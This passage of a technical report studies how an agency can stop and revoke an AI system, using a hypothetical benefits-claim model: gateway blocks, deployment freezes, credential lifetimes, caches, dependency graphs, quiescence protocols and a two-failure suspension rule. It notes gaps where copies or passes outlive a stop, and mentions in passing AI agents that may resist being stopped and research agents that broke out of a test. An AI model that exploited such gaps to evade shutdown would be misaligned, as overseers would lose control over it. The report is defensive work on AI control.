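| Pause data ingestion | 10:09 | Claims reaching the model, including half-processed ones | Jobs that use stored data, and all deployment automation |
| Freeze deployment automation | 10:11 | Releases, restarts, scaling and retraining | Copies that are already running |
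| End the model's processes | 10:12 | Those copies | Copies that nobody knows about |
| Withdraw credentials and network access | 10:14 | Access to records, and new connections | Access passes that are still valid, and links under other identities |
| Preserve logs | 10:04 to 10:16 | Loss of evidence | Everything else |
| Check for activity | 10:16 until evening | Nothing by itself | Whatever the other steps missed, until someone finds it |

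The model's decisions reach the agency's other software through the gateway. Blocking the gateway first ends most of the harm quickly, and the block works no matter how many copies of the model are running, including any that a tool restores. The block has to survive a restart of the gateway, and the release tool must not automatically remove it when correcting differences in configuration.

The engineers also need to know what the calling software does when the gateway refuses a request. It may try again every few seconds, use the last score it stored for that claimant, or approve the claim by default to avoid a delay. In the last case, the software would automatically approve 20 undecided claims a minute during the block.

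A gateway also allows a partial block. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes narrowing an agent's scope when ending its authority would cause significant loss. The fault at the agency produces wrong refusals, so the engineers could block only refusals, and most claimants would still get their money on time. That may be the better choice in some real incidents, but a revocation drill has to test the full stop because the next fault might produce wrong approvals.

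Claims that the model assessed before 10:05 are already past the gateway and keep moving until the engineers pause data ingestion at 10:09. Data ingestion includes the feeds, queues and scheduled jobs that bring new cases and data to the system. The engineers divert claims to a holding store, because simply switching ingestion off could lose applications: the sending software may stop retrying after a few attempts. The store records when each claim arrived, so that nobody loses their place or misses a deadline because of the stop. Caseworkers will need current tax and housing records to decide these claims by hand later, so the engineers should cut those feeds only where they lead to the model.

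The engineers can also use the holding store to check that the cutoff worked. By 10:30 it should contain the 500 claims that arrived after 10:05, plus any half-processed ones from the queue. If 20 are missing, the engineers need to find out whether the store rejected a minute's worth of claims or something is still deciding them.

Freezing deployment automation before ending the model's processes prevents what happened in the rehearsal. The freeze should cover the restart, scaling and release tools, scheduled jobs, and the second site. Where possible, it should apply only to the AI system, since other services may share the pipeline and the payment system may need a repair that afternoon. If an agency's scaling tool reacts very quickly, claims piling up behind the gateway could trigger new copies of the model, so the agency might freeze the tool before pausing ingestion, or have two engineers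 do both at once.

Someone must have the authority to order the freeze. In the published safety frameworks and laws behind their generic AI company, Carlucci and colleagues found a controller who could expand deployment in certain circumstances, but none who could contract it or who could pause, restrict or reroute the system. They note that the companies may well have such people without naming them in public. The same imbalance could arise unintentionally at the benefits agency if any developer can release a new version but only the head of infrastructure, who is on leave, can freeze releases.

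*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares AI shutdown with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. Those systems normally keep the plant shut down until an operator resets them. Most deployment automation resumes without a manual reset by default, so the agency has to use the freeze to require one.

The engineers can now end the processes and withdraw the system's credentials, meaning the keys, accounts and digital passes that give it access to other systems. This protects the agency if the earlier steps missed a copy. However, a pass may remain valid after the engineers disable the account behind it. If the model receives a one-hour pass at 10:13 and the engineers disable its account at 10:14, a surviving copy could alter case files until 11:13. To stay within the 30-minute limit, passes must last no more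 than 16 minutes, or the receiving systems must check at every request whether the account is still active.

The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. If the model and the caseworkers' software share an account, disabling that account to stop the model will also lock out the people who are supposed to take over. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, which sells digital identity products, gives similar advice in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. He suggests that organisations list all their agents, give each workload its own identity, and use their cloud provider's existing controls to revoke access.

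Network access is easier to cut if it was limited from the start. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to no external network, with the model hosted locally. It recommends denying connections by default and allowing only those the agent needs. The list of allowed connections then also serves as the list of connections to cut.

If engineers start by withdrawing credentials and network access, a model that is halfway through a claim may leave a half-written file, and the restart tool may respond to the errors by starting new copies with new credentials. They could also cut off their own remote access or the route that carries logs off the servers. Starting with the network makes more sense if the system is doing serious harm through a route that bypasses the gateway.

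The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them, so a system that might resist being stopped should have no access to the means of stopping it. One way is to put the controls on separate hardware. Nvidia's Sentry, a reference design released in September 2026, runs on processors separate from a server's main one and is meant to monitor and quarantine agents that go outside their limits.

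Copying the logs has to start before anything else, though sealing them comes late in the sequence. When a tool deletes a stopped copy of the model, the log files on that copy are often deleted too. The engineers start copying them at 10:04 and seal the collection at 10:16, although the gateway and other controls keep writing new entries after that. The NCSC recommends making logs immutable where possible so that investigators can trust them. *Law at the Speed of AI* also proposes recording the legal end of authority and the technical end of activity as separate events and measuring the interval between them. At the agency, the official ends the system's authority at 10:00, and the model's processes end at 10:12.

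The final check covers running processes, new access passes, changes to case files and attempts to get through the gateway. A few refused attempts are a good sign because they show that both the block and the logging work. For example, the log might show that the fraud team's software requested a score from the model at 10:17 and the gateway refused. If the log shows no attempts at all, the logging might have failed.

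The check also has to last longer than the timers in the automation. In the rehearsal, ten minutes would have been enough to catch the release tool. The noon job requires a check after noon, and a weekday drill will miss Sunday's retraining job. The observer can instead confirm that the freeze includes the retraining job, and the team can trigger it by hand in a simulation.

A script could carry out most of the sequence in a minute or two. OpenAI is aiming to go further, with fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An opinion writer in Gulf News reports that OpenAI already has a rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, under which relevant activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

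This kind of default removes much of the delay in waiting for a busy official to decide. At the benefits agency, it would also hold up 1,200 claims an hour whenever responders failed to dismiss a false alarm in time. Automating the steps but having the official give the order seems better there, provided that the engineers test the script as carefully as they test the model.

### Knight Capital's rollback

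On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release at Knight Capital, a large US stock trading firm, flooded the market with unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million. The software contained no learned model, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm describes in unusual detail how engineers tried to stop an automated system while it was running.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never removed. It also reused an order marker, called a flag, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

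When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. The function was supposed to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's original one. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked how much had been filled, without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending them. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

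Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Knight's engineers tried to find the cause while the servers kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was a natural response to a failed release, but it let incoming orders activate the old function, Power Peg, on those servers too.

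A rollback works only if the engineers are right about the cause. Blocking the servers' outgoing orders would have ended the unwanted trading whichever version of the code was at fault, and the engineers could have looked for the cause without Knight losing money every minute. Knight would still have had to deal with the shares it had already bought and sold.

Deployment automation can roll back a system without anyone requesting it. When the benefits agency's engineers end the model's processes, a release tool may treat this as a failed release and install the previous version, which might date from March and apply an old limit on rent. The order should therefore revoke the whole system, including every stored version, and the freeze should cover rollbacks as well as new releases. An engineer who wants to restore an older version can propose it as part of the return to service.

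### Infrastructure-layer simulation

An infrastructure-layer simulation is a drill on a copy or a controlled part of the real infrastructure. It tests cutting off data, deployment, network and credentials as well as the model. The term seems to have no standard definition, so an institution that claims to have run one should say what it included. If the benefits agency had copied only the model, the model would have stayed off after 10:02 and the agency would have learned nothing from the rehearsal.

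The team copies the gateway, queue, holding store, deployment automation, identity system, network rules and log store. The timings also need to match. If the release tool checks every ten minutes in production but only once a day in the copy, the model will probably stay off for the whole test. Small stand-in programs replace the payment system, the printers, and the tax and housing records. They respond roughly as the real ones would and record everything they receive.

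Using fictitious claims keeps real people's records off the test servers and lets the team give each claim a known correct outcome. Some claims should have irregular earnings to trigger the fault. The team numbers the claims so that it can account for each one at the end.

The team then injects faults, which means breaking something on purpose during the stop. For example:

| Injected fault | Question | Failure |
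|---|---|---|
| The release tool ignores the freeze | Do the gateway and credential controls hold without it? | A restored copy decides a claim |
| The gateway restarts at 10:06 | Does the block survive? | The gateway loads its old rules |
| One server becomes unreachable at 10:04 | Can a copy that engineers cannot reach still act? | Its decisions reach a case file |
| The holding store fills up | Do incoming claims survive? | A claim disappears or appears twice |
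| The log store stops accepting entries | Does the observer notice? | The drill records the silence as a pass |

Drills should start with one fault at a time, because with several the team may not know which one caused a failure. Later runs can combine faults. Losing the logs while the release tool keeps deploying despite the freeze would be particularly awkward, because the model could go back into service without anyone noticing.

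The team measures how long each step takes, when the last decision gets through, when another system last accepts the model's credentials, how many restarts the tools attempt, and how many claims go missing. It should repeat the test, giving the order at different times. The engineer in the rehearsal happened to shut down the model five minutes before the release tool's next comparison. If she repeats the test ten times, shutting down the model a minute later each time, the gap between the shutdown and the next comparison will take every value from one to ten minutes. A check one minute after each shutdown will find the restored model in at most one run, so at least nine runs will look like passes.

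Even a careful copy differs from production in ways that affect the result. Engineers tend to have full permissions in a test environment, while in production a freeze may need approval from a second person, who takes 15 minutes to answer. The model's permissions can differ too, since its real account may have gained access to extra databases over the years that a new account in the copy will lack. The team can import the real list of permissions, but only a live drill will show how long the approval takes.

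The result of a drill also depends on load. Eighty claims arrive between the gateway block at 10:05 and the pause in ingestion at 10:09. If the calling software retries each one every five seconds, the gateway will be refusing about 16 calls a second by 10:09. On a copy that receives only 100 claims an hour, it will be refusing little more than one a second, so a gateway that would slow down or fail in production could easily pass the drill.

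Undocumented links are harder, because the team can copy only what it knows about. For example, an analyst may have used her own key to connect a reporting tool directly to the model, bypassing the gateway. The tool does not appear in the approved configuration, so it will be missing from the copy. Before building the copy, the team can search several months of production logs for every account that has called the model. This will probably find the reporting tool, but it could miss a link that somebody uses once a year.

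Knight missed one of its eight servers when it installed new code, and an old function ran on that server. A copy of the system built from the intended configuration would have had the new code on all eight, so the old function would never have run. To reproduce the failure, somebody would have had to compare the real servers one by one or deliberately leave one out of date in the copy.

If an outside supplier runs the model, the agency cannot copy the supplier's infrastructure, but it can practise blocking its own gateway and withdrawing its own access. That should be enough to protect its claimants if the supplier has no other route into its systems. As the Gulf News article notes, an organisation that stops its own AI service does not stop copies of the model that others operate.

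The copy needs to be isolated from the real service. Someone might copy a configuration file without changing the payment system's address, and fictitious claims would then produce real payments. Denying all outside connections by default would prevent this. Such a mistake is a more realistic danger than a benefits model breaking out of a test as OpenAI's research agents did in July, which is unlikely.

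*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* grades the evidence for a recovery mechanism on a scale that also suits a stop mechanism. From lowest to highest, the grades are documentation, a demonstration, a measured evaluation, and a report of use in a real run or incident. A general statement that a mechanism is routinely used does not count as real use. On this scale, a freeze command in the agency's manual is only documented, and a good simulation can raise it to evaluated.

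The agency could go further without stopping the whole service by isolating one of the model's three production copies, which handles about 400 claims an hour. That copy would need its own identity and its own route through the gateway. The engineers would use real permissions and real automation while the other two copies kept running. They could start during office hours, when more people are available if something goes wrong.

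## Following the stop through connected systems

Isolating the benefits model stops it from making new decisions but does not recall the scores, approvals and letters it has already produced. The agency has to trace the effects of the stop through every connected system before it can work out a stop time.

### How earlier outputs stay in use

Since its first live drill, the agency has started sharing the model's scores with a city council, which uses them to decide who gets an emergency rent grant. The council's software keeps a copy of each score for an hour in a temporary store, called a cache, to avoid repeated requests. Caching is one of several ways a score can remain in use after the model is switched off.

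| What remains | Example | When it ends by itself | How to end it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued instructions | The payment system holds approvals from before the order | When the last payment has gone out | Cancel the approvals |
| Cached scores | The council's software keeps each score for an hour | When the copies expire | Clear the cache |
| Copied data | The fraud team pastes scores into a spreadsheet | Never | Delete or mark the copies |
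| Delegated credentials | A document-checking service holds a pass that the model gave it | When the pass expires | Make the receiving systems refuse it |
| Partners' own records | The council has told a charity which tenants scored badly | When the charity stops using the list | Ask, under terms agreed beforehand |
| People's knowledge | A caseworker remembers a score | When she has decided the claim | Give the claim to a colleague |

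Queues and caches empty themselves, but if the fraud team pasted the morning's scores into a spreadsheet at 9:30, those scores will still be there next week, with nothing to show that the agency has withdrawn the model.

Delegated credentials are easy to overlook when the model's own account has been closed. Suppose at 9:55 the model asks an outside service to check a claimant's bank statements and gives it a two-hour pass to write the result into the case file. Like the model's own passes, this one may outlast the model's account, so the service could still change the file at 11:50. Zhu and Wang add that a provider that has already accepted a job may never check the credential again, so even cancelling the pass might not stop the job.

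It is harder to time when a score stops influencing people. A caseworker might see a high risk score at 9:55, ring the claimant at 10:25 and refuse the claim at 10:45, long after the engineers have removed the scores from her screen. In the first drill, the observer recorded the last time a score appeared on a screen during a decision, which is practical but would miss this refusal. The case file shows who opened each claim and when, so the agency can find claims that somebody had opened but not finished, and pass them to colleagues who have not seen the score.

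### The slowest path

The agency can draw these connections as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a place where the model can affect a decision, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the second uses the first's output.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, use a graph of this kind for AI agents in a financial firm. When one agent fails its tests, their method blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. They prove that the blocked agents are exactly those reachable by following the arrows from the failed agent. In a simulated firm with 17 agents, the failure of a trading agent blocked six others and left ten running.

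Their arrows carry no delays, because in their design an agent can no longer run once the firm's inventory lists it as blocked. The benefits agency has no such central control, least of all over the council, so it needs to write a delay beside each arrow. The delay is the longest time for which the second place can go on using the model's outputs after the first has stopped supplying them. The last possible effect at any place is then:

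L(v) = the largest value of L(u) + d(u, v)

Here v is the place in question, u is each place that feeds it, d is the delay between them, and L is measured in minutes from the order. Project planners find the critical path through a building schedule in much the same way. Because the paths run at the same time, the agency has to wait only as long as the slowest one takes.

By the next drill, the engineers have written a script that closes the gateway two minutes after the order. The payment system takes another 15 minutes to clear the batch it already holds. If the council requested a score just before the gateway closed, it can use that score for the next 60 minutes. Every other path clears by minute 20.

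| Place | Delay after the gateway closes | Last possible effect | With a 20-minute cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | None | Minute 2 | Minute 2 |
| Payment batch | 15 minutes | Minute 17 | Minute 17 |
| Council's cached scores | 60 minutes | Minute 62 | Minute 22 |
| All other places | Up to 18 minutes | Minute 20 | Minute 20 |
| **Stop time** | | **62 minutes: fail** | **22 minutes: pass** |

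The agency's limit is 30 minutes, so the stop takes 32 minutes too long. Speeding up the payment batch would not change the result. Cutting the cache life to 20 minutes would reduce the stop time to 22 minutes. Cutting it to 10 would save only two more minutes, because the slowest of the other paths takes 20 minutes.

With a shorter cache life, the council's software may have to request scores up to three times as often, and if the gateway breaks down, the council will run out of usable scores after 20 minutes instead of an hour. These drawbacks seem worth accepting to pass the drill, and the council needs a way to decide grants without the scores in any case.

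Delays add up when one system passes scores to another. If the council passed its scores to a housing charity whose software kept them for a further 30 minutes, the charity could still be using one at minute 92. Even with the shorter cache at the council, the charity could use one until minute 52, and the agency would fail. The remedy is to send each score with the time the model produced it, and have every cache count from then. A score that the council has held for 19 minutes would then last only one more minute at the charity.

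Loops need their own limit. Suppose the fraud team's software flags a claimant because of a high score, then raises the score because of the flag. Narayanan and Nagaraj treat each trip round such a loop as a new set of points in the graph, and set a maximum number of trips. Without a maximum, an old score could circulate indefinitely. If each trip takes five minutes and the software allows three, the loop adds 15 minutes.

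Some paths are too slow to wait for. Refusal letters sit in the print queue until 18:00 (minute 480), and the fraud team's spreadsheet never clears. The agency has to block these paths directly. If the engineers remove the letters from the queue at minute 20, that path ends then instead of at minute 480.

The graph gives the latest time at which an effect is possible, but a drill records only what happens that day. If the council decides few grants that morning and all the applicants are new, it may not use its old scores, and the agency may record 20 minutes by luck. To test the path, the observer can have the council request the score for a fictitious claim at 10:01 and decide the grant at 11:00. This also shows what happens at 11:01, when the cached score expires and the gateway refuses to supply another. Some software then reuses the expired copy, which makes the graph's 60-minute delay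 wrong.

Adding partners makes a pass less likely, even if each is fairly reliable. If ten partners each have a 95% chance of clearing within the limit, and their delays are independent, the chance that all ten do is about 60%.

### Withdrawing permission and finishing the work

A stop command does not necessarily end the work in progress. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six widely used open-source frameworks for building AI agents. None of the frameworks gave the full protection that the names of these controls suggest. Some actions took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout, and others went ahead while a person was still deciding whether to approve them.

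The tests used small programs designed to expose such faults, so they do not show how often the faults occur in practice. In ordinary customer-service tasks, the models tended to make changes one at a time, and the approval fault did not appear. One framework did not allow a timeout on a tool it could not interrupt, which suggests developers can avoid at least some of these problems.

Withdrawing a permission is a single event, and the agency can record that it happened at 10:00. It is much harder to show that no work started under that permission is still active, because any connected system might hold some of it. Zhu and Wang call this second condition root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority, from which an agent's tasks, messages and credentials derive. At the benefits agency, it would be the official's authorisation for the model to decide claims. The root is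 quiescent when:

- every place that can accept an effect has a barrier against the withdrawn authority
- there is a receipt for every effect that such a place accepted after the withdrawal but before its barrier went up, or that was still open at the withdrawal
- no place accepts an effect under the old authority once its barrier is up
- every task and credential that relied on the old authority has ended, or continues under a different authority that is still valid
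- no message sent under the old authority is unaccounted for.

To reach this condition, Zhu and Wang set out a protocol with six steps:

1. A central ledger retires the old authority, refuses to issue anything more under it, and fixes the list of systems and undelivered messages to check.
2. The protocol finds every task and credential that is actually using the old authority.
3. Each system puts up its own barrier at the last point where it can still refuse an effect.
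4. The protocol matches every message that one system sent with a record that another accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
5. Each system signs a report of what it checked, when its barrier went up and what remains open.
6. The protocol combines the reports and declares quiescence only if they are complete and agree.

Matching the messages can reveal an approval in transit, which separate checks of each system would miss. At 10:03 the gateway might correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and the payment system that it has nothing left to process, while an approval is on its way from one to the other. The payment would still go out. The protocol gives each message its own identifier because comparing totals is not enough: one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

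The protocol also lets work continue if it has another valid basis. The document-checking service works for caseworkers as well as the model, so the agency can let one of the model's unfinished jobs continue by reauthorising it under the caseworkers' authority, provided this doesn't widen what the service may do. A job that needs both authorities has to end. Narayanan and Nagaraj's blunter rule would block the payment system because it depends on the model, which would hold up payments that caseworkers had approved. The benefits agency would do better to use the graph to decide where to check than to decide what to switch off.

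Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never declares quiescence falsely if nine assumptions hold. Among other things, a single issuer must control every grant of authority, records must be genuine and survive a crash, every place where an effect can occur must have a barrier, and the list of systems and connections must be complete. Two further assumptions, that every system eventually reports and that the outstanding work is finite, ensure that the process eventually finishes.

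The complete list is probably the hardest for the agency to provide, because of informal copies such as the fraud team's spreadsheet.

The researchers tested their software on 17 cases, all with the expected result. Eleven ended in a verdict on the root: quiescence in six, work still active in three, and too little evidence to decide in two. In one of the others, the software refused an attempt to reopen a message that the ledger had already closed. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified and resealed to look intact. These results suggest that the software follows its own rules, but it is still unknown whether a real payment company or council could supply the reports.

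Quiescence has no deadline, so if the agency could verify when the council's last cached score expired, the protocol could correctly declare the stop complete at minute 62 even though the agency had failed its drill. Conversely, an agency that stops timing at minute 22 without accounting for queued messages may have recorded a pass too soon.

### Scoring the agency's capacity to revoke

*The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) offers a scale from 0 to 3 for how quickly and completely an institution can withdraw software that somebody else maintains, such as a code package or a downloaded AI model. The scale is fairly easy to apply to the places on the agency's list.

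| Score | What the institution can do | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It cannot reliably find where the software is in use or prevent further use | The spreadsheet, before anyone has listed it |
| 1 | Staff can remove the software by hand from known places | The spreadsheet, once the agency knows who has copies |
| 2 | It can block or replace the software centrally | The payment system, if engineers can cancel every held approval but cannot prove that they caught them all |
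| 3 | It can find every use, block it quickly, replace credentials and produce a record of the revocation | The model behind its gateway |

Brandes also scores the software's authority, again from 0 to 3. Software that can affect production systems or regulated work gets a 3, and this clearly includes a model that decides benefit claims. Brandes requires the institution's revocation capacity to score at least as high as the software's authority. The same applies to how well the institution identifies the exact version it uses and how well it controls the software's entry into its systems, because strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another.

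The agency's engineers can stop the model in minutes and prove it, so the model scores 3. But Brandes counts clearing caches and proving that the old software is out of use as parts of revocation, so it makes sense for the agency to score every place the stop has to reach and take the lowest result. The agency then scores 0 until it deals with the spreadsheet.

Under Brandes's rule, an institution that falls short can improve its controls, give the software less authority, add another form of oversight, or refuse to use the software. The agency might remove the export button from the fraud team's software, so staff have to look up each score through the gateway. If the team cannot work that way, the agency could let staff use the scores only to decide the order in which they read cases. An old score might then delay a claim, but it could not cause a refusal.

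The scale requires "rapid" revocation but doesn't give a time, so two agencies with stop times of five minutes and five hours might both claim the top score. A drill measures the actual stop time. Brandes developed the scale by comparing different kinds of software and has not yet tested whether independent assessors would give the same scores. The scale also doesn't cover bought-in services well, so it is less useful where a supplier runs the model.

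### Suppliers and partners

The benefits agency cannot order the council to do anything, and the common technical standards do not give it that power either. *Airlock* (2026) compares stop controls in several agent frameworks and communication standards. Under A2A, a standard for communication between AI agents, an operator must cancel tasks one at a time, and success "is not guaranteed". Under MCP, which connects agents to tools and data, the receiver may ignore a request to cancel.

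An expiry time is more dependable because nobody at the council has to act on the day. Once the council's software is set up to honour it, the score lapses even if the agency's message never arrives. *Law at the Speed of AI* applies the same idea to credentials. A partner that has not heard about a revocation stops relying on the credential when it expires, so it can rely on a revoked credential for no longer than the validity period. A 20-minute credential adds the same delay to the graph as a 20-minute cache.

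*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an architecture in which revoking a credential would also cancel every credential derived from it, without a separate instruction to each holder. A partner would still accept a copied credential until notice of the revocation reached it or the credential expired. The proposal has not yet been tested empirically, but short validity periods can be adopted without the rest of it.

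A delay in telling partners can also create legal obligations. At common law, someone who has presented an agent as authorised may remain bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice that its authority has ended. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority, but the man was still liable to a trader who did not know. If the agency's system books a medical assessment with a contractor at 10:10, the contractor may similarly expect to be paid. How far the rule applies to a public body using software is a question for the agency's lawyers.

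A contract can reduce this uncertainty by stating when notice of a revocation takes effect and who bears the losses before then, but it binds only those who signed it. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that legislation determines whether an entry in a public register gives notice to everyone else.

If a supplier runs the model, it may hold claims in its own queue and return the results hours later. If the agency sends a claim at 9:59 and the decision comes back at 12:30, the gateway has to refuse it even though the request was valid when sent. The gateway should keep refusing these old results if the engineers restart the system in the afternoon, because one could arrive at 16:00 and pass for a new one.

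Some partners offer no way to check what they have done. Zhu and Wang show that if a system provides neither a full account of its outstanding work nor a barrier that outsiders can rely on, nobody can always tell from the remaining evidence whether it has stopped. A partner that has finished and one that still has a payment waiting could send the same reports. The agency should then record that partner's result as unknown, even if the partner confidently says it has stopped.

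The agency can avoid some of these results by agreeing terms with the council before it shares any scores. The council could accept a maximum cache life of 20 minutes, pass on the time at which the model produced each score, take part in drills, and list every grant it decided with an old score after the order. If the council refuses, the agency can make it look up each score without keeping a copy, which nearly eliminates the delay but leaves the council dependent on the gateway. As a last resort, the agency can stop sharing the scores.

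### Correcting past decisions

Stopping further effects does not undo earlier ones. If the model wrongly refused a claimant at 9:15, that refusal still stands at 10:22, when the agency completes its stop. Zhu and Wang treat undoing earlier effects as a separate process with its own authorisation. This is sensible for a benefits agency too, because an engineer with authority to stop payments should not also be able to take money back from claimants.

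Corrections do not count towards the stop time. If they did, a 20-minute stop followed by three weeks of reviews would count as a three-week stop and fail the 30-minute limit.

| Item | Does it count in the drill? | What remains for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Payment sent before the order | No | Check whether the claimant was entitled to it |
| Payment approved before the order but sent afterwards | Yes, at the time it leaves | The same check |
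| Refusal letter still in the print queue | Yes, if it goes out | Decide the claim again |
| Refusal that the claimant has already received | No | Reconsider the claim and contact the claimant |
| Case record that the model changed | Yes, if a new decision relies on it | Find and enter the correct information |
| Rent grant that the council refused using an old score | Yes, if it did so after the order | Ask the council to reconsider |

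Records the model has changed need attention on the day as well as in the review. Suppose that at 9:40 the model recorded a claimant's working week as 38 hours when she had worked 22. At 11:00 a caseworker, with no score on his screen, reads the entry and refuses her claim. The model has affected a new decision an hour after the order, so the agency has failed the drill. Correcting the entry might take days, because somebody has to obtain her payslips, but marking it as unreliable takes moments. If the engineers had marked all the model's entries by 10:20, the caseworker would have known to ask for the payslips.

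The review has to cover far more decisions than the model got wrong, because the agency does not know which ones were wrong. Between 8:50, when the fault began, and 10:02, when the gateway closed, the model decided 1,440 claims and got about 144 of them wrong. At 150 claims an hour, caseworkers would need almost ten hours to review them all, while new claims are also waiting. Since this fault produces wrong refusals, they can review the refusals first. If 30% of the decisions were refusals, that is 432 claims, or about three hours' work.

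The review team also needs to know when the fault began. Monitoring detected it at 9:30, and a team that started its review from that time would miss 800 earlier decisions, including about 80 wrong ones. It is safer to work backwards through samples until the errors disappear, and then go back a little further.

The agency should give the review its own deadline. If it set its tolerance of 200 wrong decisions by how many claims caseworkers could correct before the next payment date, that date is the obvious deadline. Claimants should not have to appeal to get a review, since those who assumed the refusal was right may never appeal.

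Each correction has to reach every system and team that the original mistake reached. When a caseworker reverses a refusal, the payment system has to pay the arrears and the fraud team has to remove any flag that the score produced. The council may also have refused the claimant a rent grant because of the mistake, and it will not learn of the correction from the agency's new decision letter, which goes only to the claimant.

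## The rule of two consecutive failures

If the benefits agency's system fails two revocation drills in a row, the agency has to suspend it. This rule is a proposal. No regulator or standards body appears to require it, so it has no official wording, and an institution that adopts it must decide how often to drill, which systems to cover and what counts as a failure.

The agency drills its system once a quarter and writes the rule as a sequence of states:

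| State | What the agency does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| In service | Uses the system and drills it every quarter | A failed drill |
| One failure | Keeps using the system while engineers find and repair the fault | The retest, no later than the next quarterly drill |
| Retest | Repeats the full drill | A pass returns the system to service with a clean record; a failure suspends it |
| Suspended | Has caseworkers decide the claims | The system meets the conditions for return |

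In March, the council is still using a cached score 62 minutes after the shutdown order. The limit is 30 minutes, so the system fails the drill. The engineers shorten the cache life to 20 minutes. At the June retest, the council's last score expires on time, but the payment system sends one of the morning's approvals at minute 41, and the agency suspends the system because it has failed twice in a row.

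The rule counts every failure to stop in time, whatever caused it. A second failure therefore counts even if the engineers' repair worked and the second fault had nothing to do with the first. If the rule counted only repeats of the same fault, a system with ten different faults could fail ten drills in a row and stay in service.

### What counts as a failed drill

A drill clearly fails if the stop takes too long, or if some path is still open when the observation period ends. The agency also counts missing evidence and drills that never took place as failures, because otherwise a team could avoid a second failure by losing a log or postponing the drill. Teams could try to get around each of these definitions in a different way.

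| Ground for failure | How a team could avoid it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The stop time exceeds the limit | Raise the limit, or hold the drill on a quiet Sunday | Fix the limit and a minimum claim volume in advance |
| The stop is incomplete | Leave an awkward place off the list | Have someone outside the team approve the list |
| Evidence is missing | Lose the log that would show a late payment | Count the gap as a failure |
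| The team postpones or abandons the drill | Wait until the stop is certain to work | Allow one postponement, with a new date within 14 days |

When the payment log has a gap, the agency records the result as unknown, but it counts as a failure under the rule. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a similar approach for deciding whether an AI system may operate. The organisation may not fully authorise the system while a claim about a serious harm is unresolved. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates for high-risk AI. These certificates can be suspended without any count of failures if the evidence behind them turns out to be incomplete or inaccurate.

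Counting a drill without usable evidence as a failure is hard on a team whose log server breaks down on the day. It is harder still if a partner never supplies usable evidence, because the system will fail every drill until the partner accepts better terms or the agency stops sharing scores with it. But the agency would lack the same information during a real stop.

If a real incident interrupts a drill, the agency should not count that as a failure as long as the drill takes place within the next 14 days. If the team abandons the drill because nobody can find the person who controls the gateway, that is a failure. Srivastava requires a reason, an approver and an expiry date for any exception. The exception does not change the state of the evidence, so the first failure stays on the record when a retest is postponed.

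A real stop should count too. If the official orders one in May and it takes 50 minutes, the agency learns at least as much as it would from a drill.

If caseworkers miss the fallback limit of 150 claims an hour, suspending the system would leave claimants dependent on the process that has just failed. The agency therefore records that failure separately and gives it its own repair deadline.

The easiest way for a team to defeat the rule is to hold a less demanding retest. After failing an unannounced live drill, the team could pass an announced simulation the following week and clear the record. If it did this after every failure, the system would never be suspended. The retest must therefore be the same type of drill as the failed one, with at least as many claims and no more warning. It must also cover the whole list of places, because a test of the repaired path alone would have missed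 the late payment in June.

Someone outside the engineering team should judge the result. The highest of the four levels of assurance in Srivastava's scheme requires verification by an independent function or an outside party.

### How long the rule takes to act

The time before suspension depends on *p*, the probability that the system fails a drill. First, assume that *p* is the same for every drill and that one result does not affect the next.

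Each round starts with a regular drill, and a failure leads to a retest. A round therefore takes 1 + *p* drills on average. It ends in suspension only if the system fails both, which has a probability of *p*², so the agency will go through an average of 1/*p*² rounds before a suspension. Multiplying the two averages gives:

expected number of drills = (1 + *p*) ÷ *p*²

| Probability of failing a drill | Average number of drills until suspension | Time at four drills a year | Time if retests follow within two weeks |
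|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 27.5 years | About 25 years |
| 50% | 6 | 1.5 years | About 1 year |
| 90% | 2.3 | 7 months | About 4 months |

The rule rarely suspends a system that fails one drill in ten, and it soon suspends one that nearly always fails. It works less well for a system that fails half its drills. Such a system stays in use for an average of 18 months and has an even chance of getting through the first year's four drills without being suspended.

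There seem to be no published failure rates for revocation drills, so it is hard to tell where a typical institution would fall in the table. According to Compare the Cloud's *AI Governance and Enterprise Risk*, the professional association ISACA polled more than 600 IT and business professionals in Europe in 2026, and 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. Only 21% said it could do so within half an hour, which is the agency's limit. These answers are impressions, and some organisations might do better or worse in a drill than their staff expect.

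The public reports in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* cannot provide an estimate of *p* either, because 98 of the 128 rest only on issues that users filed on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agency will have to estimate *p* from its own drills.

### Why one failure makes another more likely

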